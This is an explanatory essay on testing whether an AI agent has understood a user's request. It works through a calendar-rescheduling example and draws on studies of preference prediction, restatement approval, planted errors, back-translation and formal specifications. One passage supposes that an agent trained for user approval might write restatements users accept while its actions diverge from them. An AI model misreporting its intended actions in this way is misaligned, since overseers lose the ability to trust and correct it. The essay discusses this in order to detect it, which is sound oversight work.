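Comparing an AI's predictions with those of a model that knows nothing about the user can change how good they look. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that are each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins then predicted that person's answers in 19 new studies. Their average accuracy, measured by how close each prediction came to the person's answer, was 0.748 out of 1. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. With only 14 demographic facts about each person, the model scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the full twins.

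Accuracy slightly understated how useful the twins were. Their answers correlated weakly with people's, at about 0.20, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the model without personal information, so the twins captured some differences between individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that low average error doesn't show that a model can predict individuals, because many of the models it tested stayed close to what is typical of people in general.

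Another useful baseline is to always predict the user's most common answer. If Maya would move 30 of the 40 meetings, always predicting "move" scores 75%, which beats the model that had no input from her. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict which of two chatbot replies each of 32 trained annotators would prefer, with "neutral" as a third option. In the recommended setup, the model saw eight of the annotator's earlier judgments with spoken explanations, and accuracy on harmlessness rose from 48.2% to 58.1%. But averaged over all setups, the method didn't significantly beat always predicting each annotator's most common answer.

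He and colleagues also tested their model on cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, and it got 36% to 37% right. A model that always predicts the majority answer would get all of these wrong. They take this as evidence of real but modest knowledge of the individual. That knowledge is very modest, since guessing at random among the three answers would get 33%.

### How consistent the user is

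How well an agent can predict Maya also depends on how consistent her own decisions are. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured this by asking 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to items from the General Social Survey, using different amounts of information about each person:

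| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-written description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

With the interview and survey, the model closed 33% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and a perfect score. It closed 67% of the gap between that same baseline and people's own consistency, which is a fairer comparison because people are not perfectly consistent in their answers.

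An agent's accuracy in predicting a user's decisions can exceed the user's self-agreement, which is how often the user gives the same answer when asked about a case twice. If Maya gives her usual answer to a case 90% of the time, an agent that always predicts that answer is right 90% of the time. But two of her own answers agree only 82% of the time, because either one may be the exception.

People are least consistent on hard cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their larger experiment, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% on controversial pairs. The highest attainable score is therefore lower on a test of edge cases than on a test of ordinary ones. Repeating ten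 of the 40 cases a week later would give a rough idea of Maya's consistency.

### Personas in place of people

To save Maya time, a language model could decide the cases for her, guided by a persona (a short description of a person). Li and colleagues tried this with invented personas and checked whether the methods that worked best on the personas also worked best on people. The results generally agreed for articles and email addresses but not for moral reasoning, where a persona might state only that the person follows a Kantian code of ethics.

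Even the two successes were in reproducing the ranking of methods, which is much easier than reproducing one person's decisions. Park and colleagues found that predictions based on participants' written descriptions of themselves were hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Simulated users can also rate an agent's work more favorably than people do, as Zhou and colleagues found when they compared ratings from language models and people.

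### Choosing the cases

Most of Maya's Friday meetings reveal little about whether the agent understood her request. Any sensible reading of it would move a routine catch-up with a colleague, for example. The evaluator learns most from cases where plausible readings lead to different decisions, just as a programmer learns most from a test on which candidate programs give different outputs. To find these cases, the evaluator can write down a few readings, such as "move everything on the work calendar" and "move everything that can wait", and look for meetings they treat differently, like the budget review.

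Pairs of cases that differ in a single feature are especially useful. For example, a client might have agreed to a new time for a call in one case but not yet in the other. An agent that moves the call in both cases gets one right, but it has missed that the client's agreement matters to Maya.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used pairs like this to test whether agents know when to ask before acting. A simple keyword rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models tested did. But the rule's decision changed between the two cases in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so it mostly did not respond to the features that should have mattered. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, which made high agreement easier to achieve, but the result still shows that agreement alone can be misleading. An evaluator should give credit for a pair only when the agent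 gets both cases right.

Someone other than the agent under test should write the cases. An agent that overlooks the possibility that a meeting might have a deadline won't write a case about one, so its score will overstate its understanding. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate edge cases for the conversation, but they wrote the moral and email test cases themselves and took the articles from newspapers and magazines. For Maya, a colleague who has seen her scheduling go wrong would be a good author.

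The way the evaluator selects cases also determines what the score estimates. A random sample of Maya's past Friday meetings estimates how often the agent would be right in ordinary use. But if only 5% of her meetings are tricky, a random sample of 40 will contain two tricky ones on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Adversarial selection, which looks for cases the agent is likely to get wrong, exposes its weaknesses much faster, but the resulting score understates the agent's accuracy on an ordinary Friday. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in testing language models, where random samples are unbiased but vary a lot between draws, while picking cases for their diversity can bias the estimate.

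The evaluator can use both methods and combine the results. Suppose the agent gets 19 of 20 ordinary cases right but only 12 of 20 tricky ones. Its raw score is 31 of 40, or 78%. If tricky cases make up 5% of Maya's meetings, its estimated accuracy in ordinary use is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.93

Suppose Maya loses 10 minutes to a mistake on an ordinary meeting and 300 minutes to a mistake on a tricky one. The expected loss per meeting is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.5 minutes from ordinary meetings and 0.05 × 0.40 × 300 = 6 minutes from tricky ones. Although the agent is right 93% of the time, over nine-tenths of the expected loss comes from the 5% of meetings that are tricky, so most of the testing effort should go to those.

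### When statements and choices differ

Maya can tell the agent what she wants or show it by deciding a few cases. Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in a study of 267 people, who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the person, 71% from the written instructions, and 74% from the earlier choices. Just two earlier choices from the harder questions were as useful as the instructions.

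The instructions did worse mainly because people left useful information out of them. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's earlier choices, accuracy was 73%. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours learning from choices, so that method's advantage might shrink on less familiar cases. Still, an agent with five minutes of Maya's time should probably use some of it to ask her to decide real examples.

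Asking Maya how well the agent understands her would be less useful. Ellis and Huang had participants choose whether the AI with their instructions or the AI with their choices should act for them. When one AI was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which was not significantly better than chance.

Statements can also mislead an agent that trusts them too much. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 students who played a repeated game against AI agents. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned the most. Players could talk before each round, and many promised to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted each decision from the record of earlier decisions, with or without the conversation.

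In rounds where the student had announced a decision, reading the conversation raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have missed this drop.

The models were right to consider the students' statements but gave them too much weight. When students announced a move they hadn't yet made in that game, the models' average estimate of the chance that they would follow through was 13% before the models read the conversation and 69% after. The students followed through 40% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the estimate fell to 40%. That result rests on only 53 rounds from 20 students.

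Maya has no reason to bluff her own assistant, so she will probably contradict herself less often than these players did. But she may still say that client calls can move and then object to moving a particular one when she sees it, like the participant who accepted the .edu address. The evaluator should therefore score the cases where her decision matches what she said separately from those where it doesn't. Suppose the agent gets 34 of the 40 cases right overall. If 32 cases match and it gets 30 of those right, it got only four of the other eight right.

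### Turning the conversation into rules

An agent can predict the user's decisions from the raw transcript, as GPT-4 did in 2023, or from a list of rules that summarises it. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that uses rules. It looks through example tasks for preferences it hasn't learned yet, asks about them, and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the cases it has already handled.

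CLIPR was more accurate than the 2023 method on all three sets of simulated household tasks (83% vs. 64%, 48% vs. 34%, and 67% vs. 60%). The researchers wrote one fixed set of preferences for each task set, and a language model answered as the user. The results therefore show that CLIPR can recover preferences that someone has already written down, which is easier than discovering what a real person wants.

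Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people and again held the preferences fixed across methods. On kitchen tasks similar to the examples, CLIPR scored 84.0% and the 2023 method 69.5%. On tasks with new objects or circumstances, which resemble held-out cases more closely, the scores were 87.3% and 85.3%, and the difference was not significant.

Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's advantage to its written rules. But CLIPR also learns how accurate its earlier decisions were and can ask the user again when they are wrong, which the 2023 method can't do. Some of the advantage may come from this feedback. The feedback also means that CLIPR's later test cases are not fully held out, since the user's verdicts on earlier ones can shape the rules. To measure understanding before an agent acts, an evaluator should freeze the rules before the first test case.

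### What the test misses

Because the test covers only cases that someone imagined, the agent can score 40 out of 40 and still wrongly move the budget review. Drawing cases from Maya's old calendar helps because real events include complications that nobody would invent, but her first trip to London may raise problems that didn't come up on any past Friday.

Deciding cases can also change what Maya wants, particularly in unfamiliar situations where people form preferences as they choose. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the decisions of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a description. They found no shift in the share of people answering yes to each question, but the comparison could not detect opposite changes that cancelled out.

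In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), twelve people helped design AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Some preferred their agent's answer to their own when they saw it. One participant who had opposed automated control of appliances decided, after reading his agent's answer, that he only objected to control by third parties. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when participants answered new scenarios without seeing their agent's responses, agreement between their answers and the agent's ranged from nearly none to complete.

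The new scenarios were unfamiliar to participants, so their answers were not a perfectly stable standard either. An evaluator can check whether the conversation influences Maya's decisions by having her decide a random half of the cases before it and the other half afterwards. If the agent predicts the later half much better, the conversation may have changed her preferences as well as revealed them. However, deciding the early cases may remind her of things to mention, which would give the agent help it wouldn't normally have.

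A yes/no format also can't show when Maya has no preference. If she doesn't mind whether a meeting moves, forcing her to choose records a requirement she doesn't have. The evaluator should let her answer "either is fine" and check whether the agent can predict that answer too. Fell's agents never chose the neutral option, although the people they represented sometimes did.

Other tasks, such as writing to the client about the change, have no short list of answers. The evaluator could show several drafts and have the agent predict which one Maya would send, but an agent may pick the right draft for the wrong reason. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found suspiciously high scores on multiple-choice tests of whether models follow a user's preferences. When the preference was a dislike, the wrong options all shared the disliked feature, so a model could pick the odd one out without knowing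 anything about the user. Having models write their own answers showed the differences between them more clearly, but someone then has to judge whether each answer suits the user.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that describing a case to the agent points it to what it should consider. Almost any agent will say no when asked whether a budget review should move if the board needs its figures that evening. The same agent may never look for a deadline when it has only Maya's one-sentence request and a full calendar. Pochampally found a related gap. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. The evaluator can check for this gap by giving the agent the original request and a copy of the calendar, having it draft the changes without sending anything, and comparing the draft with the agent's predictions.

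## Having the AI restate the task and the user check it

Maya can ask the agent to describe the whole task in its own words before it touches her calendar. This way, it gets no hints from a test case. The restatement covers the goal, the limits the agent will observe, its assumptions and its planned actions. Maya approves, corrects or rejects the restatement, and the agent starts work only after she has approved a version.

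An evaluator can score the restatements in two ways. One is the approval rate, which is the share of restatements that users accept without correction. The other is coverage, measured against a reference standard that the evaluator records before the user reads the restatement. Both scores should use the agent's first version, because later versions include what the user has just told it.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the agent writes: "I'll move the five Friday meetings on your work calendar to next week, within London working hours. The weekly team meeting moves just this once, and everyone gets an updated invitation." Only the word "five" is wrong, and Maya, who is packing for London, doesn't count the meetings. She approves, so the agent scores 100% for approval. But the restatement contains only four of her six requirements. That is 67% of them, or 5% when they are weighted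 by cost.

### Four forms of restatement

What Maya can notice depends on the form of the restatement:

| Form | What Maya might read | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You want your Friday meetings rescheduled for next week." | A misread word, such as the wrong day |
| List of assumptions | "I assume that no meeting has to stay on Friday." | A wrong guess, if the agent noticed it was guessing |
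| Plan | "Budget review: from Friday 3 p.m. to Tuesday 10 a.m." | A wrong action, if Maya reads every line |
| Consequences | "The board won't have its budget figures on Friday evening." | A harmful result, if the agent can foresee it |

A paraphrase is the weakest form of restatement. The paraphrase of Maya's request leaves open the same six points as the request itself. A list of assumptions is better, but the agent can list only the assumptions it knows it is making.

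The plan avoids this problem because it lists the budget review as a meeting the agent is about to move, whether or not the agent suspects that this matters. Maya will probably spot that line among five meetings, but she probably wouldn't read far enough to spot a mistake in a list of 300 files to delete. Consequences are the easiest thing for her to react to, but an agent that has seen only her calendar can't know about the board. The plan is therefore the best choice for a short task like this one, with any known consequences listed next to the actions that cause them.

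### What an approval is worth

Approval can go wrong in three ways. Maya may overlook a mistake, the restatement may leave out the point that matters, or the agent may act on something other than what it wrote.

Suppose agents write 100 restatements for different users, and 20 are wrong, meaning that an agent following them would break a requirement. Users reject 60% of the wrong ones and, because people misread things, 5% of the right ones. That makes 12 wrong and 4 right restatements rejected, and 84 approved. Of those 84, 8 are wrong, so the check has reduced the error rate from 20% to about 9.5%. In general:

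error rate after approval = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here e is the share of restatements that are wrong, c is the share of wrong restatements that users reject (the catch rate), and f is the share of correct ones that users reject.

The approval rate of 84% shows very little without the other figures. Users who rejected 16% of the restatements at random, without reading them, would also approve 84, and 20% of those would still be wrong. An evaluator who knows c and f, however, can work back from the overall rejection rate r to the share that was wrong in the first place:

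e = (r − f) / (c − f) = (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. The estimate becomes unreliable when c is close to f, because users then reject right and wrong restatements about equally often.

Checking also takes time. If reading a restatement takes one minute and sorting out a rejection takes three, the 100 checks take 148 minutes and stop 12 errors. They save time overall if the average error would waste more than about 12 minutes.

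A catch rate of 60% can also be an average of two very different rates. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong restatements contain a false statement and the other 10 leave something out. If users catch nine of the false statements and only three of the omissions, the catch rate is still 60%, but seven of the eight errors they miss are omissions like the client's agreement, where everything Maya read was true.

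### Judging without a restatement

Without a restatement, Maya would have to guess from her own sentence whether the agent had understood her. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, tested how well people make this guess. Speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey one meaning. They then estimated whether the listener had understood that meaning.

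*Illusion of Transparency*, an essay about this bias, reports that speakers thought they had been understood in 72% of cases, but listeners understood only 61%. Speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings and wrongly suspected a failure in 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. In the terms used above, e is 39%, c is 54% and f is 12%, so about a quarter of the messages that speakers considered successful had failed. This gives a rough baseline for judging how much a restatement helps.

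Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* adds that the speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, and that listeners were just as confident when they were wrong. The article reverses the condition on the 46% figure, but only the essay's version fits the totals.

People who knew the intended meaning but only listened to recordings expected listeners to understand 56% of the time, which was not a systematic overestimate of the speakers' success. A colleague who knows what Maya wants may therefore judge better than Maya whether her request was clear.

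The gap can be larger than this. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment in which Chinese speakers thought listeners understood them 70% of the time and the listeners thought they understood 85% of the time, but the actual rate was 44%. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian listeners overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with a distant Chinese dialect, because the familiar sounds made them more confident. If familiarity has a similar effect on readers, Maya may too readily approve a restatement that echoes her own phrasing.

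### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To measure c, an evaluator can take restatements that match users' recorded requirements, put one error in some of them, and mix these with the rest. In Maya's case, the evaluator might change "just this once" to "permanently" or delete the condition that the client must agree first. The share of altered restatements that users reject estimates c, and the share of unaltered ones they reject estimates f.

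If users reject 24 of 40 altered restatements, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. Across that interval, the error rate after approval in the example with 100 restatements could range from 6.5% to 12.7%, even if f were known exactly.

In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) used planted errors on a larger scale to test automatic checks of translated manuals for farm machinery. The test set contains 5,332 errors in 24 languages, with one in each altered passage. The errors include changed numbers and units, words replaced by their opposites, "must" weakened to "should", and missing negations or conditions.

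Oksanen also included unaltered passages and 432 harmless edits, such as a decimal comma in place of a point. An evaluator of restatements should do the same, since a user who objects to any unfamiliar wording would catch every planted error without understanding any of them. The planted errors also need checking. A language model audited 192 of Oksanen's and found 7 invalid.

Tests with planted errors can still overestimate how many misunderstandings users catch. Users who expect half the restatements to be wrong will read them more carefully than Maya reads one in ordinary use, so the evaluator should plant only a few errors and spread them over several weeks. An error inserted into a good restatement may also be easier to notice than a misunderstanding that affects the whole text. The evaluator should report the catch rate for deleted conditions separately, because they most resemble the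 omissions that users tend to miss when approving a restatement. The evaluator must also reveal each planted error before the agent acts on it.

### Evidence from back-translation

The best measurements of how well people check such an account come from machine translation. Someone who can't read the target language can have software translate the result back into their own language, then compare that version with the original. Like Maya, they check an account of the result instead of the result itself. Their job is easier than hers because they have the original text, while most of what Maya wants is not written down.

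Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, concluded from a pilot with eight Czech speakers writing German that back-translation works very well for users. In a larger experiment, reported in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write messages for web forms in Czech or Estonian, with various combinations of aids. Native speakers rated the translations. Back-translation raised the writers' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change the quality of the translations.

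Some of that extra confidence was justified, since the translations averaged 4.19 out of 5. But across the experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), so it was a poor guide to which translations were good. The participants also had to improve a text they couldn't read, and some may have noticed a problem without being able to fix it. Approving a restatement is more like deciding whether to use a finished translation, a decision that two later studies tested.

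Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions. Thirteen of the translations were inadequate. The physicians first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw a label giving a separate model's estimate of how much of the meaning had survived.

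On a score that combines accuracy with confidence, the labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant. But physicians with back-translations were better at catching dangerous errors. When an antibiotic instruction was mistranslated, 94% of them refused to hand it over, compared with 53% of those with labels. When an epilepsy instruction contained a life-threatening error, 97% refused, compared with 80%.

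With back-translation, the catch rate was only 31% for a milder error in a warning about painkillers. The physicians with labels were also better at recognising adequate translations. Those with back-translations may therefore have caught more errors partly because they were more willing to reject translations in general, which the catch rate alone would not show.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of help. They showed 73 English speakers 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance translated into Spanish, half of them good enough to share and half not. Participants decided first without help and then with one of these:

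| Help | Correct decisions with help | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation of the quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The last column is a share of all decisions. Every kind of help except the highlighting significantly improved accuracy over unaided decisions. Participants gave the explanations the same helpfulness rating as back-translation and the tables, although the explanations led them to abandon correct decisions more often. With every kind of help except the explanations, participants were significantly better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones, and a user who checks a restatement needs to do both.

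To make the tables, a language model wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. This format suits restatements because it exposes omissions. Maya's agent could fill in a form with fixed entries, such as "Meetings that stay on Friday: none." She can reject that line, but if a restatement never mentions exceptions, she has nothing to reject. The form is only useful if somebody thinks of the right entries in advance.

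### Restating rules and instructions

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built *VeriPlan*, a planning assistant that shows users the rules it has extracted from their request. Users tick the correct rules and have the system rewrite the others. The assistant then checks its plan against the approved rules.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the version without the rule step significantly lower on performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Five participants stopped using that version after at most two attempts because it had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. Five also said that seeing the rules helped them make sense of messy requests and check for anything missing. A restatement may therefore remind Maya of the budget review as well as help the agent learn about it.

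The ratings and interviews that Lee and colleagues collected show that people like this step. Lee and colleagues didn't count how many wrong rules the participants approved, so the study doesn't show that people perform the step well. The ratings are also weak evidence that users catch errors, because Ki and colleagues found that people can rate a misleading aid as highly as a better one.

Medicine has a similar practice called teach-back, in which a clinician asks the patient to repeat the treatment plan. For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 US clinicians, who described teach-back as common in training and often used it with patients who spoke another language. The clinicians also asked interpreters to repeat back what they had told the patient. The study did not measure whether teach-back works.

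In aviation, a pilot reads a clearance back to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. This works well for a misheard altitude or runway because the correct reply is nearly identical to the instruction. But an agent could repeat Maya's "Friday meetings to next week" perfectly and still move the budget review. Teach-back would suit her better, provided the agent has to explain what it will do instead of repeating her words.

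Two people can be satisfied with a conversation in which one missed the other's main point, so their satisfaction is no substitute for checking a restatement. University of Chicago researchers studied junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not recognise what the departing doctor considered the most important information, yet both considered the handover high quality.

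### When the agent acts on something else

Even a complete restatement that Maya has read carefully is of little use if the agent follows a different interpretation. Oksanen found a close parallel in translation. A language model translated the altered passages back into English before and after training on the manufacturer's other manuals. Excluding missing conditions, the back-translations revealed 87% of the planted errors before training and 67% afterwards. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%. For example, if an altered passage said that the machine "should" be lighter than the tractor, the back-translation could restore the original "must".

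The trained model had seen so much similar English that it often restored the familiar sentence instead of translating the altered one. With unaltered passages, the share of back-translations that copied the English original word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. A standard translation quality score also rose, from 80.0 to 84.9, so anyone relying on it would have thought the checks were improving.

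An agent could develop the same fault if its developers trained it to write restatements that users approve. It might learn what a sensible restatement of a scheduling request looks like and produce one regardless of what it was about to do. Users would then approve more of its restatements without any change in its actions.

Oksanen had more success with a separately trained checker that read the original and the translation side by side. Training raised its detection of planted errors from 22% to 90%, again excluding missing conditions. The trained checker still caught only 62% of changed units, and most of the alerts Oksanen reviewed on real Finnish translations were false.

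For Maya, a second program could compare the approved restatement with the agent's draft changes and flag every event that the changes affect but the restatement doesn't cover. This is easier if the restatement is precise enough for a machine to check.

The evaluator can also give the restatement, without the original conversation, to a fresh copy of the model and have it draft the changes. If its draft differs from the agent's in a way Maya cares about, either the restatement leaves something open or the agent is relying on something it didn't write down. In long tasks, the comparison is worth repeating later, since the agent may lose an approved limit when the software compresses its memory.

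### Scoring a restatement without approval

Approval depends heavily on the person who gives it, so an evaluator also needs a score that doesn't depend on that person. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) show how to calculate one in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. They generated 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and pointing satellites, each with two to six goals. They then removed some of the goals and asked language models to name the complete set. The models saw the remaining goals, the true starting position, the starting position the user wrongly believed in, and the plan the user expected.

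Sikes and Sreedharan calculated the share of all goals that a model named, the share of hidden goals it named, and the share of its answers that were completely correct, with no goals missing or added. On the satellite puzzles, the open model Qwen3.5-27B named 74% of all goals and 55% of the hidden ones, but only 12% of its answers were completely correct.

The score for all goals is misleading because it gives credit for repetition. If a user has four goals and the model already knows two, it scores 50% by repeating those two. Likewise, if Maya's evaluator added "Friday meetings" and "next week" to her six requirements, the bare paraphrase would score two out of eight, or 25%, although it only repeats what she wrote. Coverage should therefore count only what the request left out, which gives the paraphrase a score of zero.

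The evaluator should also count invented requirements. On average across the five kinds of puzzle, 11% of Qwen's answers contained at least one false goal. After Qwen asked clarifying questions, which another language model answered playing the user, the figure was 36%. An invented goal can be as harmful as a missing one. For example, if Maya's agent adds a preference for mornings, it may drop an afternoon slot that suits the client.

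To apply this to a restatement, the evaluator marks each of Maya's recorded requirements as correct, wrong or absent, then counts any additions. The restatement she approved while packing has four requirements correct, two absent and no additions. The marks don't depend on whether she was paying attention when she approved it, but they do depend on how well the evaluator recorded her requirements.

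The puzzle results are weak evidence of how a leading agent would do with Maya's calendar. The models tested were mid-sized open ones, and the goals were exact logical statements. The models could also see the plan the user had in mind, whereas Maya's agent would have to work from one sentence.

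## Turning the request into tests and formal conditions

In software work, an AI can restate a request as a specification, a form that a machine can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean automatically translating an informal request into specifications. An AI that misreads the request will usually write the wrong specification, so an evaluator can find the misreading before the AI writes any of the program.

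### From one example to a full specification

Lahiri's main example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023). They took it from HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, where the second reading is the intended one.

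Lahiri describes several kinds of specification, from partial to complete:

- A test gives one input and the output it should produce. "[1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4]" is enough to rule out the first reading, but a program could pass this test and still fail on other lists.
- A condition on the result, or postcondition, applies to every input. An example is "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input". The computer can check it each time the program runs.
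- A full formal specification describes the result in logic, so that software can try to prove that the program is right for all possible inputs. Programmers write these in languages such as Dafny.
- In some specialised languages, the specification is so complete that software generates the program from it. Any misunderstanding in the specification then goes straight into the program.

More complete specifications rule out more wrong programs, but they are harder for the user to check. Almost anyone can decide whether a program should turn [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4], but few people could tell whether a page of formal conditions written in Dafny matches what they want.

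### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri scores specifications on soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects. An evaluator needs only example inputs and outputs to calculate both scores, so the program doesn't have to exist yet.

Suppose the user wants [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,3,4], in that order. The evaluator alters the correct output in five ways: [1,2,3,4], [ ], [1,3], [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4].

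| Specification | Accepts [1,3,4] | Altered outputs it rejects | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The result is a list | Yes | None | 0% |
| B. Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Yes | [1,2,3,4] | 20% |
| C. B, and every number that occurs once in the input is in the result | Yes | [1,2,3,4], [ ], [1,3] | 60% |
| D. C, with no repeats and in the original order | Yes | All five | 100% |
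| E. The result has as many different numbers as the input | No | Not scored | Not scored |

When Endres and colleagues tested GPT-4, it wrote both B and E from the same request. E is unsound because it fits the other reading of the request. Lahiri offers C as the condition for this example, but C still accepts a reordered list and a list with an extra 1.

The two scores correspond to the two ways of misunderstanding a user. If the AI misses a requirement, its specification accepts results the user would reject, which lowers completeness. If it invents a requirement, the specification may be unsound because it rejects results the user would accept.

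Studies don't all use these words the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses their meanings, calling a specification "complete" if it accepts every intended output and "sound" if it accepts only intended outputs.

### A specification that experts overrated

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested an automatic version of these scores on Dafny specifications that other researchers had already labelled by hand. One task was to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4's specification had two conditions:

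- If x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
- No element appears twice in the result.

The reviewers labelled this specification strong, but an empty list always satisfies it. Its completeness score was only 0.6. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5]. The specification rejects [6] but accepts [4] or [5] alone. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first condition fixes this, because every shared element then has to appear.

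Lahiri found at least two more specifications that the reviewers had overrated. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any value that was large enough. The method also rejected some good specifications because the tests contained copying errors, such as 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. At the time, the method could check only 64 of the 153 specifications.

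### The same gap in Maya's calendar

Maya's six requirements are easy to write as conditions on the finished calendar. For example, the budget review is still on Friday, and every meeting that moved falls within London working hours. But the calendar also satisfies all six if the agent moves nothing, just as the empty list satisfies GPT-4's conditions. The specification must also include what Maya did state, that her other Friday work meetings are now next week, except for client calls that the client hasn't agreed to move.

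To score an agent's specification, the evaluator could prepare several finished calendars and have Maya mark the ones she would accept. The specification should accept and reject the same calendars she does. If the agent forgot the budget review, its conditions will wrongly accept a calendar with the review on Monday. The agent writes its conditions before seeing any of these calendars, so it doesn't get the hints that a held-out case gives.

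A single condition can also protect things nobody thought to list. "Nothing changes except Friday meetings on the work calendar" protects the dentist's appointment, but not the budget review, which is one of the meetings the agent is allowed to move.

### TiCoder

Maya has time to judge only a few calendars, so it matters which ones she sees. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that makes this choice for programs:

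1. The user describes the program in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly.
5. The user answers that the test is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the program isn't supposed to handle that input. In another version, the user supplies the correct output.
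6. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer, then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

The score for a split is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. Suppose six of ten candidate programs turn [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] and the other four turn it into [1,3,4]. A test of whether the result should be [1,2,3,4] scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test on [1,2,3], where all ten programs agree, scores 0. If the user rejects [1,2,3,4], four programs remain.

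If all ten programs had kept one copy of each number, the first test would also have scored 0, and TiCoder would have had no basis for choosing it. Agreement between candidates can therefore mean that the request was clear or that the model misread it the same way every time. Similarly, if Maya's agent moves the budget review in all ten calendars it drafts, comparing the drafts won't reveal the mistake.

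Fakhoury and colleagues also measured how much the answers help. On 427 small Python tasks, a single program from GPT-4-32k was correct 67.1% of the time. TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct 81.6% of the time after one answer about a test and 83.7% after five, so most of the gain came from the first question. But the researchers simulated the user with a correct program, so the answers were always right. The gain also includes fixing ordinary bugs, since a test removes programs with bugs as well as programs based on a misreading of the request.

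### The user study

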